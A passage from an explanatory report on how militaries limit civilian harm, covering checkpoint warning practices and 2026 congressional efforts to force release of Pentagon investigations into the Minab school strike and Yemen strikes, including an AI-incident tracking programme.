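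American commanders in Afghanistan introduced the term "tactical patience" in 2009 for taking extra time, when the situation allows, to get better information. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a soldier at a checkpoint who fired a warning flare at an approaching car. The car kept coming, but the air was hazy, and the soldier judged that there was time for a second flare. The driver saw that one and stopped. An intermediate step like this can be worth keeping even if it sometimes causes harm. Lewis and Ilachinski also report that forces in Afghanistan gave up warning shots after a few of them had harmed civilians, and that civilian harm then rose overall because soldiers had lost one of their few ways to warn people before shooting to kill.

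These examples come from checkpoints, where the person deciding can see the car. A planner who approves hundreds of missile strikes from a headquarters has no such direct view, and so needs the written rule more.

### The bills in Congress

Armed forces cannot choose well among these safeguards without knowing which check failed at Minab, and the Pentagon has not yet published its report. Congress has tried to obtain the report through the annual defence authorisation bill, which sets military policy.

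The Senate Armed Services Committee's version would limit Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's office to 25% of its travel funds until he hands over several civilian-harm investigations. The committee approved it in June by 18 votes to 9, according to Military Times' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (2026). AP's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) adds that the investigations must be unredacted and include all relevant supporting documents. Besides Minab, the investigations cover three strikes in Yemen in April 2025. One of these hit a port and killed at least 70 people, by the count of the Houthis, the armed movement that controls the area.

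The travel limit would last until the documents arrive, whereas the House version's 30-day deadline would not start until the Pentagon finished the Minab report. The limit would put modest pressure on a very large department. The supporting documents, which might include the vetting record and Maven's logs, could matter more than the report itself.

The House passed its bill on 22 July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that it would also create a programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. The programme might not cover another strike like the one at Minab if officials classify an out-of-date record as a database error rather than an AI incident.

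Both disclosure provisions would send documents to congressional committees, but neither would require a check before a strike or a pause after one. Hudson's proposed stop rule would require a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting.

The bill has stalled in the Senate, where a vote to begin debate failed on 14 July. Defense Daily reported that Senator Tim Kaine said in November it would probably be settled together with defence spending, and that Congress faces a government shutdown deadline of 11 December with few working days left. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain after the midterm elections, in which Democrats won control of both houses. If the bill lapses, its supporters will have to start again in January, but they would then hold the committee majorities, which can subpoena the investigation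 without a new law.
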